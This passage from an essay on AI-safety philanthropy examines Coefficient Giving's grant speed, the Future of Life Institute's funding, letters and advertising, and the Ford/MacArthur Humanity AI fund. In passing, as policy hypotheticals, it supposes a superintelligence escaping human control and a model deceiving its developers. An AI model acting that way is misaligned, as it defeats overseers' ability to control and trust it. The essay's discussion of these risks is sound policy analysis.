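Berger has also warned his staff against treating grantees as subcontractors who carry out a funder's strategy. He wants staff to take responsibility for whole problems while still respecting what grantees know. This is a sensible aim, but it becomes harder to achieve as the organisation founds more of the groups it funds.

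### What speed costs in scrutiny

In 2016, Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to seek a lot of advice and reflect at length before making major grants, because well-meant work in this field could easily do harm. For instance, a foundation could discredit the whole subject by promoting a line of research without support from leading scientists. He also wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have joined the Future of Life Institute's earlier call for AI safety proposals if nontechnical staff, rather than an expert panel, had chosen the recipients.

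A 12-day approval leaves little room for that kind of consultation. An investigator who has to convince only one other person is less likely to hear about a flaw in the plan or a problem with the applicant. Coefficient responds that delay also does harm. If transformative AI is only a few years away, a research group that waits four months for a decision loses a noticeable part of the time it has. Coefficient also says that the steps it removed mattered least for grants that were clearly good enough, and that it still expects to turn down many proposals, even good ones.

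This answer is convincing for renewals, but less so for large first grants. Coefficient had known Redwood and Epoch for years, and would probably have learned little from another two months of questions. Irving and Tsimerman have strong reputations as researchers, but Resolution and the mathematics institute have no record as organisations, and $160 million is a lot to spend on finding out whether an organisation works. Paying in stages would reduce the risk, and Coefficient may be doing so with Tsimerman's $10 million, which is described as an "initial" grant.

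Rapid growth also exposes grantees to a financial risk that investigating grants one at a time would miss. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter guessed that the chance was above 10%. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both have much of their wealth in AI, and many of the new donors Coefficient expects would have even more. Another commenter replied that money might matter less after such a crash, presumably because AI progress would have slowed. But grantees would still have salaries to pay, and an organisation that had tripled in size with Coefficient's encouragement would be looking for new donors just as those donors were losing much of their wealth.

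## The Future of Life Institute and the case for public campaigning

Coefficient Giving mostly pays specialists to make AI safer. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) started out similarly but increasingly addresses the general public. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded FLI in 2014 and is its president. Another co-founder, Anthony Aguirre, is its chief executive. FLI has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe, and in 2026 it began a national advertising campaign for AI regulation.

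### Why FLI addresses the public

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is most worried about superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, FLI attributes the danger to intelligence itself. People don't need one particular weapon to overpower less intelligent animals, nor does a chess program need one particular move to beat its opponents. If that is right, engineers cannot make a superintelligence safe by listing the ways it might do harm and blocking each one.

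The argument for involving the public begins with consent. Everyone would bear the risk of a superintelligence that escaped control, but a few companies are deciding whether to build one. Their engineers may be best able to estimate the chance of disaster, but they have no special authority on how much risk other people should have to accept. FLI's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), quotes Aguirre's complaint: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Even someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely can object to a few companies making this choice for everyone.

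FLI also argues that companies will not restrain themselves. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, so even one worried about the risks has a reason to continue. It may delay a product or a training run, but it can reverse that decision if competition increases. In February 2026 Tegmark said that people's safety and basic rights should not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and he called on lawmakers to write the limits into law.

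The last part of the argument is that expert persuasion has failed. Jaan Tallinn, an FLI board member, said on a podcast in November 2023 that for about a decade he had supported people "doing AI companies' homework" on safety. Bordelon (2024), in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, quotes his conclusion that this research would not be ready in time. Tallinn planned to keep paying for it, but to concentrate on regulation and on educating lawmakers. Earlier in 2023, FLI had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, but they did not.

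The point about consent is the strongest of these. The failure of experts is much weaker support for a public campaign, because it doesn't show that advertising will work where letters did not. FLI has also had some success with officials. Bordelon reports that its lobbyists helped get rules on foundation models (large AI systems that other products build on) into the European Union's AI Act by talking to policymakers. FLI could reply that policymakers listen more closely when voters are worried, which is plausible but needs evidence of its own.

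### The research programme of 2015

In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI later that year, then gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI put $6 million of this toward grants through a request for proposals. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), these were the first grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

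In March 2015, FLI reported that it had received almost 300 applications, from researchers seeking about $100 million in total (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Expert reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. In July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 teams would share about $7 million over three years. About one applicant in eight succeeded, and the grants covered only about 7% of the money requested.

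The winners worked on different questions. Three projects tried to make AI systems learn what people want from how people behave. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University studied how a system could explain its decisions. Other teams studied the economic effects of AI and human control over weapons, and a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre worked on policy. Open Philanthropy liked this variety because nobody knew which lines of research would matter once AI systems became dangerous.

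Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. The grant also solved a problem with Musk's gift, which had to go out at $2 million a year for three years. FLI could not spend all of it if it chose any projects lasting only one or two years. Open Philanthropy's money could pay for the shorter projects, and its staff persuaded many other applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

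Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, sat on the expert panel, so it was not entirely separate from the funders. He argued for 11 proposals that probably would not have reached the second round without him, and ten of them advanced. Four of the ten won grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), but the panel turned down at least four others. His support could therefore help a proposal reach the second round, but it did not guarantee a grant.

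FLI was then an all-volunteer organisation and ran the programme in a hurry. It told finalists that they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000, which may have driven some strong applicants away. Open Philanthropy also found fewer excellent first-round proposals than it had expected from FLI's estimate. It blamed this on FLI's conflicting roles as its partner in choosing projects and as an organisation seeking its money.

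By 2017, FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme and 87 workshops that its grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy's programme officer thought four of the projects were especially likely to help the field grow and nine more were promising. Eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism movement who might well have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about proposals that were about safety in name only, where researchers carried on with their existing plans. Many of the grants were around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. The programme introduced new people to the subject at low cost, but the number of papers is poor evidence that it did more than that, because some would have appeared without FLI.

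One side effect of the programme involved a much larger funder, the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of American academic research. An official there contacted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, partly because of an open letter from FLI on research priorities. Russell then argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was already campaigning at this stage. Its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announces the research grants alongside an open letter, signed by thousands of people, calling for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons. FLI later made two short films about such weapons, which by its own count have more than 75 million views combined. The balance between research and campaigning changed afterwards, as did the amount of money behind both.

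### A gift in dog-themed coins

In 2020 FLI spent less than $500,000 and paid its officers nothing. In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a volatile cryptocurrency that he had apparently received as a gift days before. Ben Cumming, FLI's spokesman, told Bordelon that the donation came to $665.8 million.

FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 and its tax filings, collected on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, show what happened next.

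| Year | Contributions received | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.1m | $1.7m | $0.6m |
| 2020 | $0.5m | $0.5m | $2.4m |
| 2021 | $670.5m | $16.1m | $537.1m |
| 2022 | $0.02m | $379.0m | $11.6m |
| 2023 | $4.9m | $16.3m | $1.2m |
| 2024 | $21.1m | $17.4m | $5.1m |
| 2025 | $45.2m | $46.2m | $4.3m |

FLI received the $665.8 million gift as cryptocurrency and never had that much in cash. It recorded losses of $124 million on asset sales in 2021 and $90 million in 2022, together almost a third of the gift's stated value, presumably because it sold the coins for less than they were worth when they arrived.

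FLI's net assets fell in 2022 because it had moved most of the money elsewhere. Cumming said in 2024 that the "vast majority" had gone to a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants) and to other nonprofits that mainly manage assets. One of FLI's related organisations, the Lightcone Foundation, held $147.7 million in 2022, according to Grantable's *Lightcone Foundation* profile. The foundation is separate from the Lightcone Commons grant rounds. In 2025 it gave FLI $45.2 million, and a single donor accounted for 99% of FLI's income that year. Aguirre sits on the boards of both FLI and the foundation.

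It is unclear how much of Buterin's gift remains. FLI's own balance of $4.3 million doesn't show this, because Lightcone sends FLI money as needed. Lightcone's 2022 assets would cover only about three years of grants to FLI at the 2025 rate, but those assets exclude any money in the donor-advised fund and any later investment gains. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page says only that some of the gift serves as an endowment.

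The gift made FLI unusually independent of donors. Buterin attached no conditions and has no role in FLI's decisions. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* reports that he has warned of an "authoritarian" push on AI from FLI, though he also praised one of its recent declarations. A group that relied on annual donations would have to take such a complaint very seriously, but FLI can ignore it, as it can ignore most other outsiders. This independence is a little uncomfortable for an organisation whose main argument is that a few people shouldn't make decisions for everyone else.

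### Fellowships and other grants

Some of the new money went to researchers. In 2021 FLI announced a multi-year $25 million grant programme and named its doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships after Buterin. Doctoral fellows received $40,000 a year plus $10,000 for research costs, according to CHAI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021). The postdoctoral fellowship later offered $80,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities, with the same $10,000 for research. *November 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) reports that outside reviewers assessed almost 100 applications from 18 countries in the first round. FLI suspended the doctoral fellowship after the November 2025 deadline.

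FLI also supports work that has little to do with AI. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* profile lists about $620,000 for university research on the consequences of nuclear war and $1.1 million to launch Wise Ancestors, a platform for conserving biodiversity. Aguirre is also on the board of Wise Ancestors. Another $2.95 million went to the Improve the News Foundation, which works on the quality of public information.

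Judging by its 2025 accounts, FLI may not be mainly a campaigning group. It spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants to charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. The grant total is almost four times the $7.08 million in Manifund's count of FLI's AI safety grants, probably because the accounts include other causes and perhaps affiliated organisations. But grants and outreach overlap, since FLI has offered grants to groups that want to educate the public about AI and pays video makers through its Digital Media Accelerator. Some grantees also advise governments, including four that were advising the US government's new AI Safety Institute by March 2024.

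### Letters, scorecards and advertisements

FLI published its best-known letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories included Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A letter like this costs little to produce. Its signatories lend it their reputations, journalists get a story, and politicians can raise the subject more easily. But nobody has to do what it asks, and according to Longterm Wiki, the laboratories did not pause, despite over 33,000 signatures.

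In addition to the letter, FLI spent $180,000 on lobbying Congress in 2023. Tegmark spoke at a Senate forum on AI and attended the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) treats the summit and the new European rules as signs that governments had come to share FLI's sense of urgency, though many other people were also pressing governments at the time.

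The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which FLI launched in October 2025, asks for much more than the pause letter did. It calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would end only once scientists had reached a broad consensus that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. By late October 2026, 134,015 people had signed, about four times as many as signed the pause letter.

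Both conditions have to hold, so either scientists or the public could keep the prohibition in place. It would remain if researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence but most people still did not want it, or if voters wanted it but scientists were still worried. This fits FLI's view that safety and consent are separate questions. However, the statement does not explain how large a majority of scientists would count as a consensus, who would measure public support, or whether one country's voters could decide for the rest of the world. A government that wanted to act on this statement of principle would have to settle these questions first.

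FLI also publishes scorecards that compare the safety practices of AI companies. Companies have a reason to publicize good results and have to explain bad ones to journalists, customers and their own staff. FLI bases the scores partly on a survey that it sends to the companies. For the December 2025 edition, five leading companies took part in the survey for the first time, which gave the public new information. FLI concluded that company practices fell short of public commitments and that the best performers were pulling further ahead. The scorecards are probably FLI's most useful work for a reader who doesn't share its fears, because they get companies to disclose things that can be checked. But a company that expects a bad result can decline to answer the survey.

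In February 2026 FLI turned to advertising with *Protect What's Human*. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, reports that the campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting with six to seven figures each in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The $8 million maximum is more than FLI's entire media and outreach budget for 2025. All five states were due to elect a US senator that November. Hardin presents the campaign as a response to the political action committees through which technology companies oppose regulation and support their preferred candidates.

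The advertisements praise the "hands that carve, shape, teach and care" and argue that a machine can't take pride in a hard day's work. Their published text doesn't mention a bill, so the campaign probably doesn't count toward the $250,000 limit on grassroots lobbying.

FLI's case rests on the right of ordinary people to decide, but its advertising tries to influence their decision, which makes it an odd way to find out what they think. FLI can fairly answer that its opponents are spending heavily too, and that voters can't make a considered choice about a danger they have never heard of. These are good reasons to inform people, but less convincing reasons to run an advertisement about craftsmen's hands, which contains very little information about AI.

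### Conservatives, churches and parents

The pause letter's influence came mainly from the scientists and technology executives who signed it. For the superintelligence statement, FLI recruited signatories from both the left and the right of American politics. They include the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser, Susan Rice. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed, as did Prince Harry and Meghan. The religious signatories include the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI.

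In March 2026 a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups announced the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which sets out shared principles, whereas the superintelligence statement made a single demand. The declaration warns against companies that replace people in more and more roles and concentrate power in unaccountable institutions. It asks for AI that protects people's dignity and liberty and strengthens communities. FLI followed it with the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day meeting in Washington that brought together more than 650 leaders and advocates, according to FLI's *Communications* page. The meeting gave groups a chance to plan together, and FLI hopes it will lead to a lasting movement.

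FLI has also looked for allies in particular communities. It publishes essays on AI and Protestant thought and a guide to the Pope's first encyclical, which is about AI. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or partners). Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, spoke for the advertising campaign. Hardin's announcement also stresses that President Trump's voters support regulation and distrust their leaders' closeness to big technology companies.

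Each of these groups brought its own concerns, and the message changed to include them. The superintelligence statement's press release still lists human extinction among the dangers, but it begins with lost jobs, lost freedoms and the erosion of dignity. In the announcement of *Protect What's Human*, Aguirre talks about work, intimate life and AI's influence on young people, and doesn't mention superintelligence. FLI's policy papers from July 2026 include one on child safety and another on liability for catastrophic harm. FLI had already tried to link present and future dangers in a 2023 letter with the youth group Encode Justice, but those dangers are now central to its appeal to voters.

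The wider message lets a mother who fears chatbots and a scientist who fears extinction both support stronger regulation without first having to persuade each other. It also makes the campaign harder for politicians to dismiss as the work of one party.

But the allies may not want the same laws. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed the superintelligence statement and then complained that AI might "groom our kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies". He said this was what technology companies really mean by superintelligence. He was describing harmful consumer products, but FLI uses the word differently. A legislature could respond to him with strict rules on children's chatbots and leave the development of superintelligence unrestricted. FLI would then have to hope that people who joined because of chatbots would stay to campaign against superintelligence. After the midterm elections in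 November 2026, FLI announced that the pro-human movement was "winning", but politicians can promise to protect children from chatbots without promising to prohibit superintelligence.

### Objections and replies

Critics of FLI's statements often point out that a famous person's signature is not evidence. Stephen Fry and Prince Harry have no special knowledge of AI, and a Nobel Prize in physics or economics doesn't qualify someone to judge whether engineers can control a superintelligence. FLI relies for that judgement mainly on Russell and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio argues in Hardin's release that scientists must first work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". The other signatories matter more for the argument about consent, because an actor's or a pastor's opinion counts for as much as a scientist's on that question.

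This reply is partly convincing. The scientists on the list show that serious experts hold the view, but the list can't show how many of their colleagues disagree. Because FLI's own first condition is broad consensus, it should be careful about treating a few eminent names as the opinion of the field. The 134,015 signatures have a similar weakness as evidence of what the public wants, since they come only from people who chose to sign. The national opinion poll FLI commissioned for the launch is better evidence.

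A more practical objection is that nobody could enforce a ban. Superintelligence is defined by what a system can do, which developers may not know until they have trained it. Inspectors would need some earlier sign, such as the amount of computing power in use, and countries that do not trust each other would have to let them in. A ban in one country might also just move the work to another.

Russell answers that the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He sees it as a demand for adequate safety measures in a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction. This is a reasonable way to read the two conditions, since governments ask the makers of other dangerous products to show that they are safe before selling them. But the statement uses the word "prohibition", and in the same press release Tegmark says that experts want to "ban" superintelligence.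 FLI gets the attention that a ban attracts, and Russell then defends something milder. Even his version requires someone to check which companies have met the conditions.

FLI's narrower proposals are easier to enforce. It has called for AI development licences, which a government could deny to a known company or revoke. In September 2026 it asked for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Regulators would have to decide how much AI assistance is too much, but they could look for it in a laboratory's daily work before a superintelligence existed. These measures would not stop a determined government from building superintelligence in secret, but they might slow the companies now closest to building it.

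Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who doubts that advanced AI threatens human existence, told Bordelon that licences and limits on open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, could protect the leading firms from smaller competitors. She also worried about FLI's influence on officials who do not understand the technology well. Cumming rejected the idea that FLI is helping companies like Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. He called its efforts modest compared with what large technology companies spend fighting regulation, and Bordelon notes that Meta and IBM have pushed governments away from strict safety rules. Cumming is probably right about the money, but a rule can favour large firms even if some of them oppose it, because they can afford lawyers and safety staff that a start-up can't. FLI would answer Mitchell better by showing how its licences would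 exempt small developers.

Some people who share FLI's fears worry that loud campaigns discredit the researchers who work on the problem. Karnofsky had a similar worry about crude media coverage. FLI says it uses evidence-based methods of communicating risk and tries to emphasise steps that would reduce the risk. A little early evidence supports its approach. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had the impression that press articles had recently become more accurate about AI safety and more sympathetic to the people who worried about it, though the foundation could not tell whether FLI's programme had helped.

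That verdict applied to a period when FLI spoke mostly to scientists. In 2026 Aguirre was telling voters that AI is "creeping into our most intimate spaces", and researchers who need an AI company's cooperation may not want to be associated with that message. But Bengio and Russell have signed FLI's most ambitious demand, so at least some leading scientists do not think the association harms their credibility. Younger researchers have more to lose from it, and a list of signatures cannot show how many of them chose not to sign for that reason.

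## Ford, MacArthur and their partners: the case for starting from present harms

The Ford and MacArthur foundations, like the Future of Life Institute, want people to have more say over AI. They start with systems already in use, while the institute asks the public to help stop a technology that nobody has built yet. An employer may buy software that sorts job applications, a school may buy an AI tutor, and a council may approve a data centre that raises its neighbours' electricity bills. The applicants, pupils and neighbours often have no part in the decision. Ford, MacArthur and eight other American foundations now fund work on such problems through Humanity AI.

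### Why begin with harms that already exist

Researchers can measure at least some present harms. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The software misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. In a later audit, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found that all three companies had sharply reduced their errors for darker-skinned women. Funders can see both the fault and the improvement, which they cannot do with a catastrophe that has not happened.

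The evidence is weaker for some other harms. The Chronicle of Philanthropy mentions children who turn to chatbots for company, deepfake videos that spread misinformation, the fossil fuels that power AI systems, and economists' fears for entry-level jobs. Engineers can meter a data centre's electricity, but it is much harder to tell how many people a fake video misled, or whether a firm would have hired a graduate if it had not bought an AI system.

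The foundations also argue that these harms fall on people who can do little about them. A rejected applicant usually can't see how the software scored her, and the next employer may use the same product. Data & Society's *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026) gives a broader example from Atlanta, where the nonprofit's researcher Anuli Akanegbu studied job training. Officials and companies there urged workers to become "AI literate" without specifying the skills they meant. A worker who then can't find a job seems to have trained too little, even if good jobs are scarce. Akanegbu calls this vagueness strategic, because it shifts responsibility for unemployment onto a mostly Black workforce. Her claim about motive is hard to prove, since officials may be vague because nobody knows which skills employers will want, but in either case workers bear the consequences of training for the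 wrong ones.

The foundations conclude from this that the people affected should help decide how AI is used on them. The Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* goes further, saying that the communities most affected should have "the greatest say". The reason is partly fairness and partly that those communities know things that developers and officials don't. The National Lottery Community Fund's *£3m to help communities shape the future of AI*, which announces a similar British programme, gives the example of a charity that helps people claim benefits. Its staff could notice that an algorithm was making bad decisions and warn a network of 50 community organisations.

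This is a good argument for listening to the people affected and giving them reasons for decisions, but "the greatest say" is harder to defend. A data centre's neighbours put up with the noise and the bills, while most of its users live elsewhere. The neighbours may also disagree, because the building brings tax revenue. Someone has to decide who speaks for the community, and the best-organised residents may not be the ones with the most to lose.

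The foundations can also argue to people who worry mainly about the future that regulating today's AI prepares governments for later risks. A government that regulates hiring software needs inspectors, the power to demand a company's records, and outside groups that notice when officials neglect their duties. All of these could later help it regulate more dangerous systems. The European AI Fund (2022), as the European AI & Society Fund was then called, credited its first grantees with strengthening civil society's voice while the European Union was writing its AI rules. It then turned to enforcement and technical standards, which require the same organisations to keep operating for years.

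The EU's AI Act supports this argument. The European Commission's 2021 draft dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. Legislators later added duties for the developers of the most powerful general models, which FLI had lobbied for. Amending a bill already in progress was probably much easier than starting one about catastrophic risk. But the rules on hiring and credit did not cover the larger danger until someone pressed for more. Legal powers also carry over to new risks better than technical skills do. An inspector who can measure bias in hiring software won't necessarily know how to tell whether a model is deceiving its developers.

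### The groups that came first

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, the first large philanthropic fund for AI ethics, began in 2017 at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. It had about $26 million. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, which eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up, each committed $10 million. The Knight Foundation, best known for supporting journalism, added $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and investor Jim Pallotta gave smaller amounts.

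The initiative funded research at the two universities and made grants to outside groups. In 2019, for example, it awarded $750,000 to seven projects on AI and the news. It was set up to spend its money rather than keep it as an endowment, and it has since ended without leaving a permanent joint centre. Of its founding donors, only the Omidyar Network later helped found Humanity AI.

Ford and MacArthur mostly supported independent organisations that criticise the industry. One was the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded to continue her research and to campaign against harmful uses of facial recognition. By 2023 it had received at least $1.9 million from Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, Sloan and the Mozilla Foundation. Ford also started a fund to fight algorithmic bias against disabled people.

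Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute in 2021, a year after she lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Its initial $3.7 million came from MacArthur, Ford, Rockefeller, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. The institute studies AI's effects on marginalised groups. Gebru wanted it to be free of technology companies' influence, and foundations were among the few donors who could fund such an institute. These foundations also regularly fund the AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded in New York in 2017 and which works more on policy.

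Buolamwini and Gebru's research helped persuade Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back from facial recognition in 2020. It was not the only cause, since the companies acted during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, but it gave the protesters and the companies' own staff a specific fault to point to. The foundations can claim only part of the credit because *Gender Shades* appeared before much of their money arrived. They did more to help Buolamwini and Gebru continue their work than to make the original discovery possible.

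### How Humanity AI works

The Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, the Siegel Family Endowment and the Omidyar Network started Humanity AI as a joint commitment in October 2025. The Omidyar Network also has a stake in the AI company Anthropic. The funders came to AI from different fields. Mellon and Doris Duke support the arts and humanities, Ford works on inequality, and Mozilla and Siegel already funded technology in the public interest.

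The partners chose five areas, and each agreed to make grants in at least one. The examples in the table come from the first pooled grants and from MacArthur's own. The funders do not assign every grant to an area, so the examples are placed in areas by subject.

| Area | What the funders want | An example | Eligible in the 2026 open call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | AI that respects rights and freedoms | Center for Democracy and Technology, $500,000 for work on laws and regulations | No |
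| Education | AI that serves students' interests | Student Defense, $500,000 for guidance to colleges, especially poorer ones | Yes |
| Humanities and culture | Protection for artists and their work | Kinfolk Tech, $500,000 for art and technology about collective memory | Yes |
| Labour and economy | AI that helps workers instead of replacing them | Washington Center for Equitable Growth, $1 million to measure AI's economic effects | Yes |
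| Security | High standards for those who build and use AI | AI Now Institute, $2 million for work on national security | No |

The term "security" is unusually broad here. The MacArthur Foundation's launch announcement illustrated it with driverless cars and automated credit decisions, which are matters of ordinary consumer protection. The AI Now grant shows that it can also cover military and intelligence matters. Some work on catastrophic risk might fit, but none of the five areas is specifically for it.

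Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, the nonprofit that manages Humanity AI's pooled fund, also employs the initiative's staff. According to Humanity AI's recruitment notice, *Executive Director*, a steering committee of funders sets the direction, and the director reports to its co-chairs. Beth Goldberg became executive director in July 2026. She had spent eight years at Jigsaw, a Google unit that develops free public-interest technology. There she helped residents and officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, use AI to run a large digital town hall (Omidyar Network, *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society*, 2026).

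The foundations will give most of the $500 million directly rather than through the pooled fund, each choosing its own grantees under the shared themes. The partners call this "aligned" grantmaking. The MacArthur Foundation announced $10 million in aligned grants. AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics received $2 million each. The Pulitzer Center received $1 million to expand its network of reporters who investigate AI, and Data & Society received $500,000 for work on civic engagement.

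Aligned grantmaking is quick to start, since ten boards don't have to agree on each recipient. But the partners describe the $500 million as new investment, and this arrangement makes it hard to tell how much of it is new. A foundation that has supported artists for decades could count a grant on AI and copyright that it would have made anyway. Outsiders could check this only if each member published its aligned grants alongside what it was already giving.

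The commitment is also modest compared with the partners' wealth. Ford has an endowment of about $16 billion, and the 5% rule for private foundations requires it to distribute roughly $800 million a year. That is eight times what all ten partners together have promised Humanity AI per year, on average.

### The first pooled grants

The pooled fund announced its first awards on 12 May 2026. The fullest version of the announcement, on the Ford Foundation's website, lists ten grants of $500,000 each, plus $3 million for a project called AI Civics, for a total of $8 million. The partners set aside another $10 million for an open call, so most of the headline figure of "more than $18 million" did not yet have a recipient.

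The number of grantees varies between accounts because some partners shortened the list. The Mellon Foundation's website lists nine organisations with $500,000 grants and omits the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice. The full announcement has twelve grantees, evidently these ten plus the two organisations behind AI Civics, Data & Society and the Digital Public Library of America. Data & Society (2026) puts its own share at $2 million. The Digital Public Library of America reported $1.1 million, according to a May 2026 notice from Japan's National Diet Library. The two shares add up to $3.1 million rather than the announced $3 million, probably because of rounding.

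The ten organisations do varied work. AI Now and the Center for Democracy and Technology work on policy, and DAIR supports researchers who come from the communities they study. TechEquity presses technology companies over their economic effects. The Council on Foreign Relations will analyse AI policy for officials and the public. The Partnership on AI brings together campaigners, academics and the industry that several other grantees criticise.

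The Siegel Family Endowment says the money is not for "thought pieces" about what AI should be, but the Council on Foreign Relations received its grant partly to generate ideas and promote informed discussion, which is close to the same thing. Such work can be useful, especially when officials know little about AI, but it does not directly give warehouse workers more control over the software that monitors them.

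Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), announced on 10 September, comes closer to the foundations' own argument. It is for projects in which the people most affected set the goals and lead the work, and it offers $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years, paid upfront where possible. Applicants can try to change the rules on AI, build systems that communities control, or oppose uses of AI that communities do not want. For instance, teachers could hold an assembly to write guidelines for their schools, or workers could challenge surveillance by their employer.

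Humanity AI will not fund projects that mainly teach people to use AI, promote particular tools, or do research without helping communities act. These restrictions give the call a clearer purpose than the first ten grants had. They also mean that a university group with a good idea for measuring harm needs a community partner before it can apply. By contrast, the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders promised $1 billion over 15 years in 2025 for AI tools to help public defenders, social workers and similar staff.

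Applications closed on 21 October 2026, and Humanity AI has not yet announced any winners. If it awards the full $10 million, it could make between 10 and 133 grants.

### AI Civics and the public library

Data & Society, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of technology, designed AI Civics as an alternative to lessons in "AI literacy". Suppose a school district plans to buy an AI tutor. A literacy class would teach parents how to use it and perhaps how to spot its mistakes. A civics class would also explain when the school board votes on the contract, what parents can ask the district to disclose, and how other districts have written their rules. The parents could then try to change the contract or stop the purchase.

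The idea came partly from a series of public events that Data & Society held with the New York Public Library in autumn 2025. Parents were worried about chatbots and homework, and workers about their jobs. Some people used AI every day but suspected that it had hidden downsides. Many asked what they could do together. The attendees were hardly a typical sample, but in a June 2025 Pew survey that Humanity AI's partners cite, half of American adults said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. In other Pew research, 55% wanted more control over its use in their own lives.

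In the first phase, Data & Society and the Digital Public Library of America will bring people together in libraries across the United States. Data & Society plans to work with a local partner to write materials, such as a guide to how the city government uses AI, and to train people to teach from them. It will then publish the materials free for other places to adapt. Later it hopes to work with unions, religious congregations and education groups. The grant lasts two years, but Data & Society wants to find partners through 2029, so it will probably need more money.

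Libraries are a sensible place to start because they already serve people who would never go to a meeting on technology policy. The Digital Public Library of America knows them well, and the MacArthur Foundation had supported it long before AI Civics, with $250,000 in 2020. MacArthur has also paid for its work on algorithmic bias in the systems that libraries use to find information. But the two partners may not want quite the same thing. According to the National Diet Library's summary, the American library plans to help people use AI tools as well as evaluate them, which sounds much like literacy. People may need some of both, since a parent who has never tried the AI tutor will find it hard to argue about the contract.

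The local focus also has a legal advantage. US tax rules treat school boards and zoning boards as administrative bodies, not legislatures, so private foundations can generally pay for efforts to influence their decisions. AI Civics can therefore help people press these boards for a particular result without exposing its funders to the tax on lobbying.

It is unclear how neutral the lessons will be. Data & Society says it wants to build "democratic power" over the institutions that create and promote AI, and most of its examples involve people resisting or restricting a system. A public library also serves residents who want the data centre for its jobs, or who have a disabled child who benefits from the AI tutor. AI Civics is civic education only if its materials help those residents make their case too. Otherwise it is a campaign, and libraries will have trouble defending it to the officials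 who fund the libraries.

European funders are more open about wanting to change people's minds. The European AI & Society Fund's *Call for proposals* offers €2 million for organisations to develop and test new ways of talking about data centres, jobs and young people's lives. The fund says the technology industry has dominated public understanding of AI for too long. The programme is more like FLI's work on public messages than a library course, though its subjects are much closer to daily life.

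### Rare disasters, small grants and unclear results

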